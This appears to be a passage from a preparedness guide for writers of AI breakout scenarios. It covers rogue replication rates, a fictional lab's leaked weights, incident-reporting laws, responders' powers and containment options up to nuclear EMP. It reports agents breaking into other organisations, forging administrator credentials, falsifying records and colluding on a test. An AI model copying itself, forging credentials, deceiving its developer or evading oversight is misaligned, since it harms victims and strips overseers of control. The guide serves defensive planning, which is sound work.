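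Both arguments can be right, because the first is about growth and the second is about survival. One copy needs 32 chips, which is an unremarkable order, but 100,000 copies would need 3.2 million. An escaped model might therefore be very hard to wipe out and still never grow large enough to compete with the lab it came from. The *Rogue Replication Timeline* describes roughly this situation, but with a large population of rogue AIs. In that scenario, governments can't eliminate them without closing most data centres, which would cost too much, and the AIs get past many of the identity checks that cloud companies introduce.

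Older test results suggest a different bottleneck. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven leading models on tasks that an agent would need to do to replicate. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models did consistently well at obtaining computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto it and keep their access. AISI also cautioned that a model able to do each task might still fail at the whole sequence. If this pattern still holds, an escaped agent would obtain computing power easily but often fail to start a copy on it, and many of the copies that did start would soon lose their access, making the doubling time long and the halving time short. Newer models may no longer have these weaknesses.

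A smaller model can run outside a data centre. In October 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) described Anthropic's experiments with household devices. A model with 26 billion parameters, split across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each, ran at 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed a million tokens take about a month, whereas many of the agents in the July break-in used several million in days.

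They also tested whether models could spread across a closed network of eight simulated devices. GLM-5.2, the downloadable model that Hugging Face had used for its investigation, reached all eight in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 at this by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate. They think the number of copies of such a replicator would double in days, with no central point where anyone could shut it off.

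According to Nolan, Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux project and runs the software company CIQ, pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the models, that the instructions told them to spread, and that the target machines required no password. He wrote that "The experiment was engineered to succeed" and that even then it fell short of its headline. He is right about the set-up, and the researchers largely agree with him. Saxton (2026) notes in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that they treat the spreading results as an upper bound and write that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

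Only the trend withstands Kurtzer's objection, and it is a forecast that should have the label "extrapolated". Anthropic also competes with the companies that give such models away, so it would benefit if people feared those models.

Saxton tried a much smaller model, with 1 billion parameters, on the cheap computer that controls some of the lights at home. The model ran, but it also tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist and was not on its list of permitted devices. A model that fits on cheap hardware may not be able to do much, so 100,000 copies on TV boxes would be a very different threat from 100,000 copies of a leading model. At 15 boxes per copy, 100,000 copies would need 1.5 million boxes. That many might not be hard to find, since Halstead and Righetti note that worms written by individual hackers between 1998 and 2005 infected up to tens of millions of systems.

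Because Larkfield's model is large, 45 days is the better default. The 9-day figure suits a severe variant of the scenario, and a planner who uses it should be ready to explain where so many chips come from.

### Checking the November 2026 figure

The timeline forecast 100,000 rogue AIs by November 2026, its first date, with governments hunting them and the public briefly in a panic. That date has now arrived, and nobody has reported anything like this. According to Zhou and Freeman, no complete rogue replicator yet existed outside simplified tests in mid-October.

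According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), thousands of agents, which researchers believe were OpenAI's, had used the abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a timed test. Volunteers traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a high school chemistry class's wiki. Most of the finds consisted of a handful of posts, and outsiders had not confirmed many of them.

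Those thousands differ in kind from the timeline's 100,000. The agents on the wiki left messages on other people's sites, but as far as anyone knows they ran on their developer's machines, and the developer could switch them off. Volunteers could not tell who was running the agents on most of the newer sites, so a few independent ones may be among them. A hidden population of 100,000 is much less plausible, because the timeline's rogue AIs are conspicuous and most spend their time trying to make money from strangers.

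The timeline assumed that a capable model would be free to download by the middle of 2026, and GLM-5.2 came fairly close, completing every step of an easy version of the task. The forecast was wrong about what would happen next. Either the expected wave of people setting such models loose with money and instructions did not follow, or the models they released failed to survive, and no published evidence shows which.

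Meanwhile, misbehaviour inside the labs came early. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and the report on the wiki, told Axios, "We undersold how misaligned AIs would be this early". A scenario that delays replication should not automatically delay everything else by the same amount.

A planner who still wants the timeline's growth curve can move its start. If the first small replicator appears in mid-January 2027, soon after the date Zhou and Freeman's trend suggests, then with a 9-day doubling time and no copies removed, there would be 100,000 copies by mid-June, seven months later than in the timeline. With a 45-day doubling time, there would be ten.

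### Working backwards to the last chance

So far the Larkfield story has run forwards in time. A writer who works only in that direction tends to find out too late that nobody in the story could have changed the ending. The writer can avoid this by also working backwards from the bad outcome and asking, at each earlier step, what would have had to be different to prevent it.

The outcome must be measurable, and "the agent is out of control" is too vague to measure. A scenario could instead assume that responders can find and shut down at most 20 copies in one coordinated operation, and that any copies they miss will start the growth again. The figure of 20 is invented, but it gives the scenario a point of no return, which is the day the agent has more than 20 copies.

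With one copy on 8 March and a 9-day doubling time, that day is 16 April. OpenAI needed nine days to find and stop every copy on its own premises, so it would be optimistic to allow less time for the same operation on other people's. Larkfield therefore has until about 6 April to start.

In the version above, Larkfield learns on 26 March that its weights are gone. There are four copies, and it has 11 days to organise the operation. If the lag is 55 days instead of 12 and everything else stays the same, Larkfield recognises its agents on 29 April and discovers the missing weights on 8 May. By then there are about 110 copies, and it is a month too late for the operation. With a 45-day doubling time, however, there would be only two or three copies on 8 May, and it would take more than four months to reach 20. The slower response fails only if growth is fast, so any debate about Larkfield's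 monitoring has to start with access to chips.

The writer then keeps going back, past the exit, to earlier chances to prevent it. On Monday 8 March, somebody could have interrupted the transfer. On Friday evening, the second employee could have opened the file before approving it. On Friday morning, the on-call engineer could have paused the test, and the weights would never have moved. Prevention would have been easier at each earlier point, but there was also less reason to act. The engineer had seen only one alert and didn't know that weights were involved, whereas Larkfield knew nearly everything by 26 March.

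So the timeline should mark the last moment when any action could have worked. It should also mark the last moment, usually earlier, when an easy action could have worked and somebody had enough information to take it. In this story, that earlier moment came when the second employee had the request on the screen and the authority to refuse it.

Hindsight is the risk in this method. Once the writer knows which alert mattered, the engineer who dismissed it looks careless, and readers will conclude that Larkfield needs better engineers. A fair entry for 5 March includes the other alerts the engineer dismissed that week, all of them correctly.

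## Deciding who responds, in what order and with what powers

On the evening of Friday 5 March, one Larkfield employee can keep the weights inside the lab by refusing a request. Three weeks later, stopping the escaped copies requires action by cloud companies, police and probably a foreign government. The people who learn of a breakout first can act within minutes, but only on their own systems, and officials with wider legal powers tend to hear last.

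For each responder, a scenario writer needs to know what they can see, what they can order and whom they must tell.

### The lab's staff and leaders

The on-call engineer sees alerts, logs and often the agents' written reasoning. The engineer can usually stop a run, but company rules may require a manager's permission first. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff traced the activity correctly but still let the test continue. Planners should therefore specify in the scenario who is authorized to stop a test and who covers for that person at weekends.

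RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* suggests that developers and cloud companies maintain a distinct AI risk function, with formal routes for escalating a problem. It helps to keep that function separate from the teams running the tests, because an engineer whose team is waiting for the results is badly placed to decide whether to stop a test.

Larkfield's leaders can stop every test, secure the weights, call the victim and tell the public. Each step harms the company in some way. For example, an announcement invites lawsuits, and stopping every test delays the next product. In a realistic scenario, the leaders therefore hesitate, and the writer has to decide for how many hours.

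### The victim

The billing firm's staff can see what an intruder does on the firm's server and can lock it out, but they can't ask Larkfield to stop the test because they don't know Larkfield is involved.

The firm's legal duties don't help much with that, because the clinics and data protection authorities it may have to notify don't investigate AI agents. If the firm is American and patients' records leaked, federal health-privacy rules give it up to 60 days to tell the clinics it works for. In the EU, an organisation responsible for personal data has 72 hours to tell a data protection authority.

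Hugging Face publicly announced its break-in within days. A less open firm that discovered a break-in on 10 March could wait until 9 May and then tell only its clinics. If Larkfield were relying on the victim to report the break-in, and the number of copies doubled every nine days, there would be nearly 120 copies by then.

### Cloud and network companies

A cloud company knows who rents its chips, how they pay and how much they use. It usually doesn't look at what they run. Its terms of service let it suspend an account without a court order, so it can switch off an escaped copy faster than any government can. But somebody has to tell it which account to suspend, because a customer who pays on time, like the one in the Larkfield story, doesn't stand out.

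Network operators can block addresses, which is a cruder tool, since an agent can move and other customers may share the address.

The AI incident laws of California, New York and the EU require developers to report incidents. A cloud company that suspects a customer can call the police, but those laws don't require it to.

### Police and cyber agencies

Police generally learn of a breakout when a victim reports a crime by unknown people. With a warrant, they can seize servers and demand customer records, but only within their own country.

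Assigning criminal responsibility for a breakout is difficult because criminal statutes traditionally depend on proving human intent, as Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, points out in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the July attack. Ohm told senators on 30 September 2026 that existing negligence, product-liability and consumer-protection laws may offer some ways to hold a company responsible. He urged them to consider strict liability, under which a company pays whether or not it was careless, for cases where an agent injures or kills somebody or damages critical infrastructure.

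On 29 September, the campaign group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the July attack broke the state's existing computer-access law. The group wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Even if the group wins, the order would serve to deter future attacks, so a lawsuit belongs in the aftermath section of a scenario.

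The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main US civilian cyber agency, can warn and advise companies. It can give binding orders to other civilian federal agencies, but not to Larkfield or the billing firm.

At the same hearing, Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos asked for a clearer federal point of contact during attacks. He described an AI system that steered an attacker towards the control network of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette added that many small and midsize American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks properly. A scenario can reasonably have such a utility spend the first day of an attack working out whom to contact.

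### When a developer must tell a government

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, these developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat.

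The definition does most of the work. As enacted in 2025, the law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm. An analysis for the California Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.
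- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The July attack injured nobody. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. There might have been a case for the fourth category, since the agents falsified some of their records. But Wijk and colleagues were still working at OpenAI when Snow testified, and the higher catastrophic risk would have been hard to show anyway.

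For Larkfield, this means that a copy of the weights could leave the lab and run on rented chips for weeks without anyone having to report it to California, as long as nobody got hurt and nobody could show that the model had deceived its developer.

New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline, requiring a developer to report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has happened. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it would be in force for Larkfield. Illinois has a similar law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, groups the three states together because their laws all cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

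In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". The voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 sets deadlines in days for the companies that sign it. It is the only one of these texts that expressly mentions a model copying itself out of the lab.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it |
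|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | One of the four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent public threat | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act | A safety incident, as the act defines it | 72 hours | State government |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious cybersecurity breach, including a model's exfiltration of its own weights | 5 days | AI Office |
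| EU Code of Practice | A death | 10 days | AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | AI Office |

If Larkfield has signed the Code and sells its models in Europe, it must report the break-in to the AI Office by 22 March, five days after recognising the agents as its own. It learns about the weights on 26 March and must report that by 31 March. With copies doubling every nine days, there would be about six by then, and Larkfield would have six days left to start its shutdown operation. The second report would therefore arrive barely early enough to be useful, and only if the AI Office knows how to act on it.

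All of these deadlines run from the day the developer discovers the incident or its own part in it, so a lab that fails to recognise its agents hasn't missed a deadline. OpenAI told the public a day after making the connection, so none of these rules would have made the news public much sooner. They could have mattered a good deal in June if the law had required a report when staff first found agents on other people's networks.

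California also requires large developers to send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, even if no incident has occurred. These are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. An official might therefore already have a summary that covers Larkfield's agents, though it could be nearly three months old and describe an earlier model.

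The penalties differ even more than the deadlines. The law firm O'Melveny puts California's maximum at $1 million per violation for large developers. The EU can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales, or $300 million for a company with $10 billion in sales.

Some California politicians and OpenAI want to close the gap in state law that the July hacks exposed. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have chosen the stricter original draft. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state in August to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, an order that *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*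 (LAist, 2026) describes as reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, also concludes that California must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It defends the law as a way of producing evidence for later policy. That defence is fair, but the law produced no report on the most informative incident of its first year.

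### The European Commission's test case

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It has since looked into three sets of events.

The earliest case was the German wiki. On 7 September a Commission spokesperson said that OpenAI had sent an incident report and that the Commission was monitoring the matter closely. According to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), the agents were allowed to read the wiki but not to post on it, and they posted about 18,000 messages. A planner should decide in advance whether it counts as a breakout when agents misuse a site they are allowed to visit.

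The other two are the attack on Hugging Face and an incident at Anthropic, in which a Claude model reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed that the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information on "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, adds that the companies had volunteered documents but the office found them insufficient.

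On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations in the EU. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

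Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted in October that it is disputed whether the Act covers these events. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before its developer puts it on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so legal experts doubt that the Commission can apply the Act to them. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research.

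The exemption's plain wording favours OpenAI on its unreleased research model, but much less on the attackers that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. The exemption also doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions". That phrase seems to refer to deliberate trials, and no court has decided whether it applies to a test that reaches the real world by accident.

A scenario writer can leave the legal question open because the timing is clear enough. Bloomberg's report came 136 days after OpenAI's announcement. The AI Office can demand documents, fine a company and restrict the sale of a model in the EU, but restricting sales doesn't affect an unreleased model in a lab or a stolen copy running on someone else's chips. The AI Office therefore belongs in the aftermath, unless the writer invents faster powers for it.

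### AI safety institutes

Government institutes such as the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, can assess how capable the escaped model is, which police can't. Given a copy of the model, their staff could test how well it avoids detection or obtains computing power.

But these institutes work by agreement with developers and can't order a company to stop a run. If Larkfield prefers not to share its unreleased model, an institute has only the public ones to study. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes this dependence in exercises that RAND Europe developed with AISI and the Canadian institute Mila. Senior German, Dutch and French officials had no trustworthy way to assess a fictional model's risks themselves and had to rely on whatever its developer chose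 to tell them.

### National security officials

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) described the basic problems for national governments two years before the July attack. It examined how well the US federal government could detect and respond to three scenarios. In the first, a company loses control of an AI system it is using to automate its research. In the second, a foreign state steals a model's weights. In the third, a company publishes weights that help people make biological weapons.

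They found weaknesses at three points:

- Detection. Developers had to report the results of formal safety tests under a 2023 executive order, but not a dangerous ability that somebody happened to notice in the middle of development.
- Escalation. A junior official who received a warning might not know whom to tell, and a senior one might not see why it mattered.
- Response. Officials had only recently begun to think about such events, and a leak of the weights would remove most of their options.

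Wasil and colleagues proposed that in the first 48 hours the government halt development of the dangerous system, secure its weights and bring AI and national security experts together. These steps make sense while the weights are still in the lab, but in the third Larkfield scenario officials could do little more than bring the experts together. Wasil and colleagues make a similar point about theft, where they focus almost entirely on prevention.

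Their ten recommendations include regular government interviews with lab employees, a hotline staffed by people who would recognise an AI emergency, and inspectors based inside the companies, as in the nuclear industry. They also call for a dedicated federal office, written plans with triggers, regular drills and a clear division of work between agencies. The other three are more training for officials, better protection of model weights, and channels for warning other countries quickly.

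President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, which ended the federal reporting duties. State laws have partly replaced them, with the thresholds described above. Gaudette was still asking for a clear federal contact in September 2026. Escalation can also fail earlier than Wasil and colleagues suggested, before a warning reaches a junior official who might mishandle it. At OpenAI, the warning stalled inside the company.

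A year later, RAND published a fuller treatment, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). It defines loss of control as situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The July attack arguably fits this definition, depending on how much weight one puts on "potentially". It does not fit the stricter definition of Stix and colleagues, because it did so little damage. Two officials relying on different credible reports could therefore agree on the facts but disagree about whether the emergency plan applies.

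That is close to what Somani and colleagues themselves found. They divide a response into detection, escalation and containment.

They found no consensus on which abilities could lead to loss of control or on the best warning signs. Governments rely on developers to test and monitor their own models, with little outside checking, and a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Models with downloadable weights are even harder to monitor because anyone can modify them unobserved.

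They found that companies' safety frameworks take inconsistent approaches to escalation, and that there is no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response.

They warn that firewalls, malware detection and other ordinary security tools are essential but may not be enough to contain an AI system, and that any measure may fail if the system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

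The report recommends that governments, developers and others agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. Governments should share more information, track large computing resources, consider mandatory incident reporting, give lab employees a protected channel for disclosures, and help secure model weights and key algorithms. Developers should write and practise escalation protocols, prepare fast, flexible containment measures, and work with researchers on better standard tests. Institutes and outside researchers should help developers build safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. The report also recommends coordination between countries, more research on containment, and a stronger safety culture, with security designed in from the start.

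The July attack is stronger evidence for the diagnosis than for any single remedy. A threshold that required someone to stop the test might have changed a lot, but better benchmarks would have made little difference.

Agreement on thresholds has been slow. Shamir and colleagues published their findings 11 months after the RAND report, and the European officials in their study still spent time debating what kind of event they were facing instead of responding to it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a severity scale with indicators to watch. At level 5, control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised and few ways to contain the system remain, so an emergency plan that starts there would start too late.

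Until governments agree on something better, a scenario can use triggers that people can check. Larkfield's government might require a call to its cyber agency within a day of any agent activity on another organisation's systems. Any unexplained transfer of weights could require ministers to meet the same evening. Both rules are invented, but an official can tell within minutes whether either applies. If the trigger were "loss of control", officials would first have to agree on what that meant.

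### Congress since July

American lawmakers reacted quickly to the 2026 incidents, mostly by asking questions. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 11 August, 51 House Democrats had signed letters to the two companies and called for hearings. In September the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI (Solender and Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (ABC News, 2026) describes separate demands for information from each party.

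Hawley then chaired the 30 September hearing, where Ohm and Gaudette spoke. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to testify. Hawley argued for liability, saying "if you break it, you pay for it". Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, worried that policymakers don't know how many incidents there are, because companies may never report many of them.

Senator Joni Ernst said that China would not pause AI development if America did. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted this, asking why a government that restricts the internet so heavily would let rogue agents loose in its own economy.

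Congress can summon executives and pass laws, but it can't contain an agent. The president and the security agencies might try to act under general emergency powers, but nobody has tested those powers against an AI lab.

### Foreign governments

If a copy of Larkfield's model runs on chips in another country, only that country's authorities can seize the chips. They probably won't know about the copy until someone tells them, and whoever does will have to admit that the model escaped.

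China's stated position gives some reason to think its officials would take a call warning them of an AI breakout. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that the 2025 update to the AI safety framework of TC260, a Chinese standards committee, added "prevent loss of control" as a principle. The update also calls for more consensus on tackling the risk together. But the principle doesn't set up a hotline, and a government that receives such a warning might prefer to keep a copy of the escaped model's weights.

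European officials in RAND's exercises debated whether to share what they knew about the threat with only a few trusted partners or more widely, even with potential adversaries. They concluded that international arrangements have to exist before a crisis, because negotiating them during one takes too long.

### A table for the scenario writer

| Responder | Can see | Can order | Must tell | Gap |
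|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab's on-call staff | Alerts, logs, agents' reasoning | A halt to one run, if company rules allow it | Their managers | Often unclear who may stop a test alone |
| Lab's leaders | Whatever staff pass on | A halt to all runs; locking away the weights | State and EU authorities, above a threshold | Weights can leave without a report to California |
| Victim | Its own systems | Nothing beyond its own systems | Clients or data protection authorities, if personal data leaked | Cannot tell whose agent it is |
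| Cloud company | Customer, payment, usage | Suspension of an account | Nobody, under the AI incident laws | Doesn't know which account to suspend |
| Police | The victim's evidence; records, with a warrant | Seizure of servers in their own country | Foreign police, if they want help abroad | Criminal law looks for human intent |
| CISA | Whatever victims report | Measures at civilian federal agencies | Other agencies, by practice | No clear contact point for victims |
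| AI safety institutes | Models that developers choose to share | Nothing | Their own governments | Access depends on agreement |
| EU AI Office | Incident reports; documents it demands | Fines; limits on sales in the EU | National authorities, where relevant | Takes months; research exemption in dispute |
| National security officials | Intelligence; whatever reaches them | Uncertain | The president or ministers | No agreed threshold for an emergency |
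| Foreign governments | Their own networks | Seizure in their own territory | Nobody, without an agreement | No channel made for the purpose |

The writer should then check the calendar. Larkfield discovers on 26 March 2027, Good Friday, that its weights are gone. Offices in Brussels, London and Berlin are closed until the following Tuesday, and by then there are five copies.

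## Choosing measures to contain the agent, and what follows them

While offices in Brussels are closed for Good Friday, Larkfield's staff can still replace every password the agents might have copied, search their own network for anything the agents left behind, and ring the cloud companies, which have people on duty all weekend. Measures like these come first because they start quickly and do little harm to anyone else. The table lists six measures, from the least to the most drastic.

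| Measure | Works if | Speed | Cost to bystanders | How a scenario can show it failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the runs | The model runs on the developer's own machines | Minutes after a decision | Almost none | Staff stop one run and other agents carry on its project |
| Revoke access | Responders know which accounts and keys the agent holds | Minutes for the lab's own, days for other people's | Some users lose access | The agent holds a key that nobody listed |
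| Lock down the weights | No copy has left | Hours, then days to find every copy | None for an unreleased model, high for one on sale | A forgotten copy keeps running |
| Get cloud companies to suspend accounts | Somebody can name the accounts | Hours | Low, unless they suspend the wrong customer | A copy at another company survives |
| Isolate networks | One party controls the network the agent is using | Minutes for a firm, days for a country | Moderate to severe | The agent has already moved on |
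| Shut down data centres | Responders know the buildings, and no copy runs elsewhere | Seconds to cut the power, days to agree on it | Severe | The copy restarts from a backup when the power returns |

The speeds in the top three rows draw on OpenAI's experience in July 2026. The other speeds are estimates, so an assumption sheet should label them "invented".

### Inside the lab

Stopping a run is easy, so the delay comes from deciding to do it. OpenAI has since decided that, for its most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity if they can't establish that the alert is false within 30 minutes of being paged. On 19 July that rule would have stopped the runs about five hours sooner. It might not have helped on 27 June, because staff might not have rated the alert that severe. A scenario can test such a rule by giving Larkfield's first alert a medium severity rating.

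A developer can also automate the decision. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, an online essay, proposes capping the number of steps an agent may take without human approval and cutting it off if it uses too much computing power. Agents with exceptionally large reasoning budgets drove the July attack, so a cap would probably have stopped many of them. It would also have ended some honest attempts at hard tasks. Researchers who need results would be tempted to raise the cap.

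Revoking access fails when the agent can issue itself new credentials. On 13 July, OpenAI's agents obtained a signing key for the package service and used it to forge administrator credentials. Once an agent has such a key, cancelling accounts one by one does little good. Responders have to replace the key, and they may not know the agent has it.

Locking away a model's weights is easiest when nobody is paying to use it. OpenAI's research model had no customers, but GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, had many. A writer who wants Larkfield's leaders to hesitate could have the escaped model also running in a product that hospitals use.

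### Outside the lab

On 26 March, four copies of Larkfield's model are running on rented chips. If cloud companies suspend three of them and miss the fourth, there will be four again by 13 April, given a nine-day doubling time. Suspending them one at a time may be worse, because the remaining copies could notice and move. Larkfield would do better to ask the companies to watch quietly and then act together, although every day of waiting adds about 8 percent to the number of copies. The companies should also keep the disks, since the records on them may lead to other copies.

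Responders need private communications to watch the agent without alerting it. In July, the agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform, so responders can't assume a company's chat system is private. *Non-technical strategies* compares the problem to a chess game in which one player sees the whole board while the other sees only their own pieces and the opposing pawns. Larkfield's staff should plan the operation on phones and accounts that have never been connected to the affected network.

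Isolating a network stops commands from getting out, but it doesn't stop a model from running on machines inside it. If the billing firm disconnects its server, its clinics have to wait for their money, while the agent may lose only some notes.

Cutting the power to a data centre is cruder still. A copy of Larkfield's model needs about 32 chips. In a hypothetical data centre with 32,000 chips, stopping that copy this way would also stop the 31,968 chips serving other customers. Cutting the power makes sense only if the operator can't tell which chips the copy is using, or no longer controls them.

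### Gruetzemacher's framework

A government also has to decide when a drastic measure is worth the harm it causes. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), by Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, proposes a way to match responses to incidents. It uses the definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers cases where nobody controls an AI system any longer and people could get control back only at extreme cost, or not at all.

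No response plan can help if regaining control is impossible, so the useful work has to happen beforehand, by changing the world so that regaining control after the same event would be extremely costly instead. For extremely costly cases, Gruetzemacher separates adversarial loss of control, in which an AI intentionally undermines human control, from accidental loss of control, which arises from how systems and institutions fit together. For example, people might depend on AI so heavily that they can't collectively decide to switch it off, or many AI systems might interact too fast for anyone to supervise.

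Accidents call for circuit breakers, which are automatic measures that people set up in advance and can reset quickly. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading when prices plunge. They work because an accident ends once the systems involved stop triggering each other. If a circuit breaker fails, the systems should disconnect by default.

Because an adversary adapts, Gruetzemacher recommends escalation instead of circuit breakers. Officials would authorise harsher measures step by step and keep each one in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. Developers could install circuit breakers now with little political difficulty, whereas escalation requires national security officials to agree beforehand on who may order which measures.

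Three severity classes then set the scale of the response.

| Class | What the incident justifies | Adversarial case | Accidental case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Local measures, up to a single data centre | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system, AI sent against it | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, points where a human must approve |
| 1 | Serious restrictions on critical infrastructure | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, a coordinated international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting of national networks, emergency controls on computing |
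| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Shutdown of power and production, accepting catastrophic harm to prevent an existential one | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, separation of cross-border infrastructure |

Class 2 measures would probably disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people. Gruetzemacher considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for these measures because a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe.

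Responders judge which class applies by looking at how deeply AI is embedded in infrastructure. They also look at how capable the adversary is or, in an accident, how fast events are moving.

| Case | Not deeply embedded | Deeply embedded |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, less capable | A nuisance that resists shutdown but is fairly easy to contain | A swarm of self-copying agents, individually unsophisticated but hard to eradicate |
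| Adversarial, highly capable | A short window after escape, before the agent has backup machines | A power-seeking AI that has prepared for countermeasures |
| Accidental, slower | Weakened oversight that people can readily restore | Gradual loss of control over years as human skills fade |
| Accidental, fast | A chain of failures, like a flash crash in a financial market | AI systems that reinforce each other across several kinds of infrastructure |

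Larkfield's agent has four copies in late March and is at most a nuisance. If nobody removes any and the number doubles every nine days, there will be about 2,000 by mid-June, and the agent will be turning into a swarm even if it is no smarter than it was in March.

Gruetzemacher suggests using a class of measures once the damage from the incident exceeds roughly what those measures would do. This keeps officials from damaging a power grid in response to a stolen database. But when copies of the agent are multiplying, most of the damage is still to come, and responders who wait for that level will miss the period in which less damaging measures work. A better test compares the damage a measure would do with the damage it would prevent.

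The July attack doesn't fit neatly into either category. The agents deliberately got around controls, which looks adversarial, but they were trying to pass a test, and nobody planned their cooperation. In early July, OpenAI in effect responded as if to an accident. It fixed the fault, reset the service and resumed testing, but the repair didn't last. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework doesn't explain how responders would tell which kind of case they face. Inside a lab, there is little downside to treating an agent that gets around a control as an adversary until somebody has shown otherwise.

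A contained agent may still exist, perhaps as dormant copies on ordinary people's devices, and lifting the restrictions would then restart the crisis. So Gruetzemacher adds a step called threat neutralisation, which means eliminating the agent before normal service resumes. Machines would restart in a limited "safe mode" for checks. The surest method is to replace the affected equipment and never reconnect it, but few governments would pay for that.

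Recovery comes last. Gruetzemacher would judge it by its speed, whether government continues, and whether people can still change course. A recovery that restored every network but left them under one company's permanent control would count as poor.

### Three global measures

Governments know least about what would work in Class 2. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice against a rogue AI that had spread around the world and threatened humanity or the survival of the US government. It leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, and considers three with global reach.

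A nuclear warhead detonated high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics. At its strongest, the pulse would induce about 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, enough to ruin small components. Vermeer thinks this could help only if four things were true:

- The pulse would have to damage the right equipment. A windowless building with metal siding weakens it tenfold, and large computing facilities may be similarly well shielded. Nobody can be sure of the effect without trying it.
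- The US would need enough warheads. A strong pulse covers roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and a tenth of the world's land about 150, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover.
- The attack would have to harm the AI more than it harmed people's ability to fight back.
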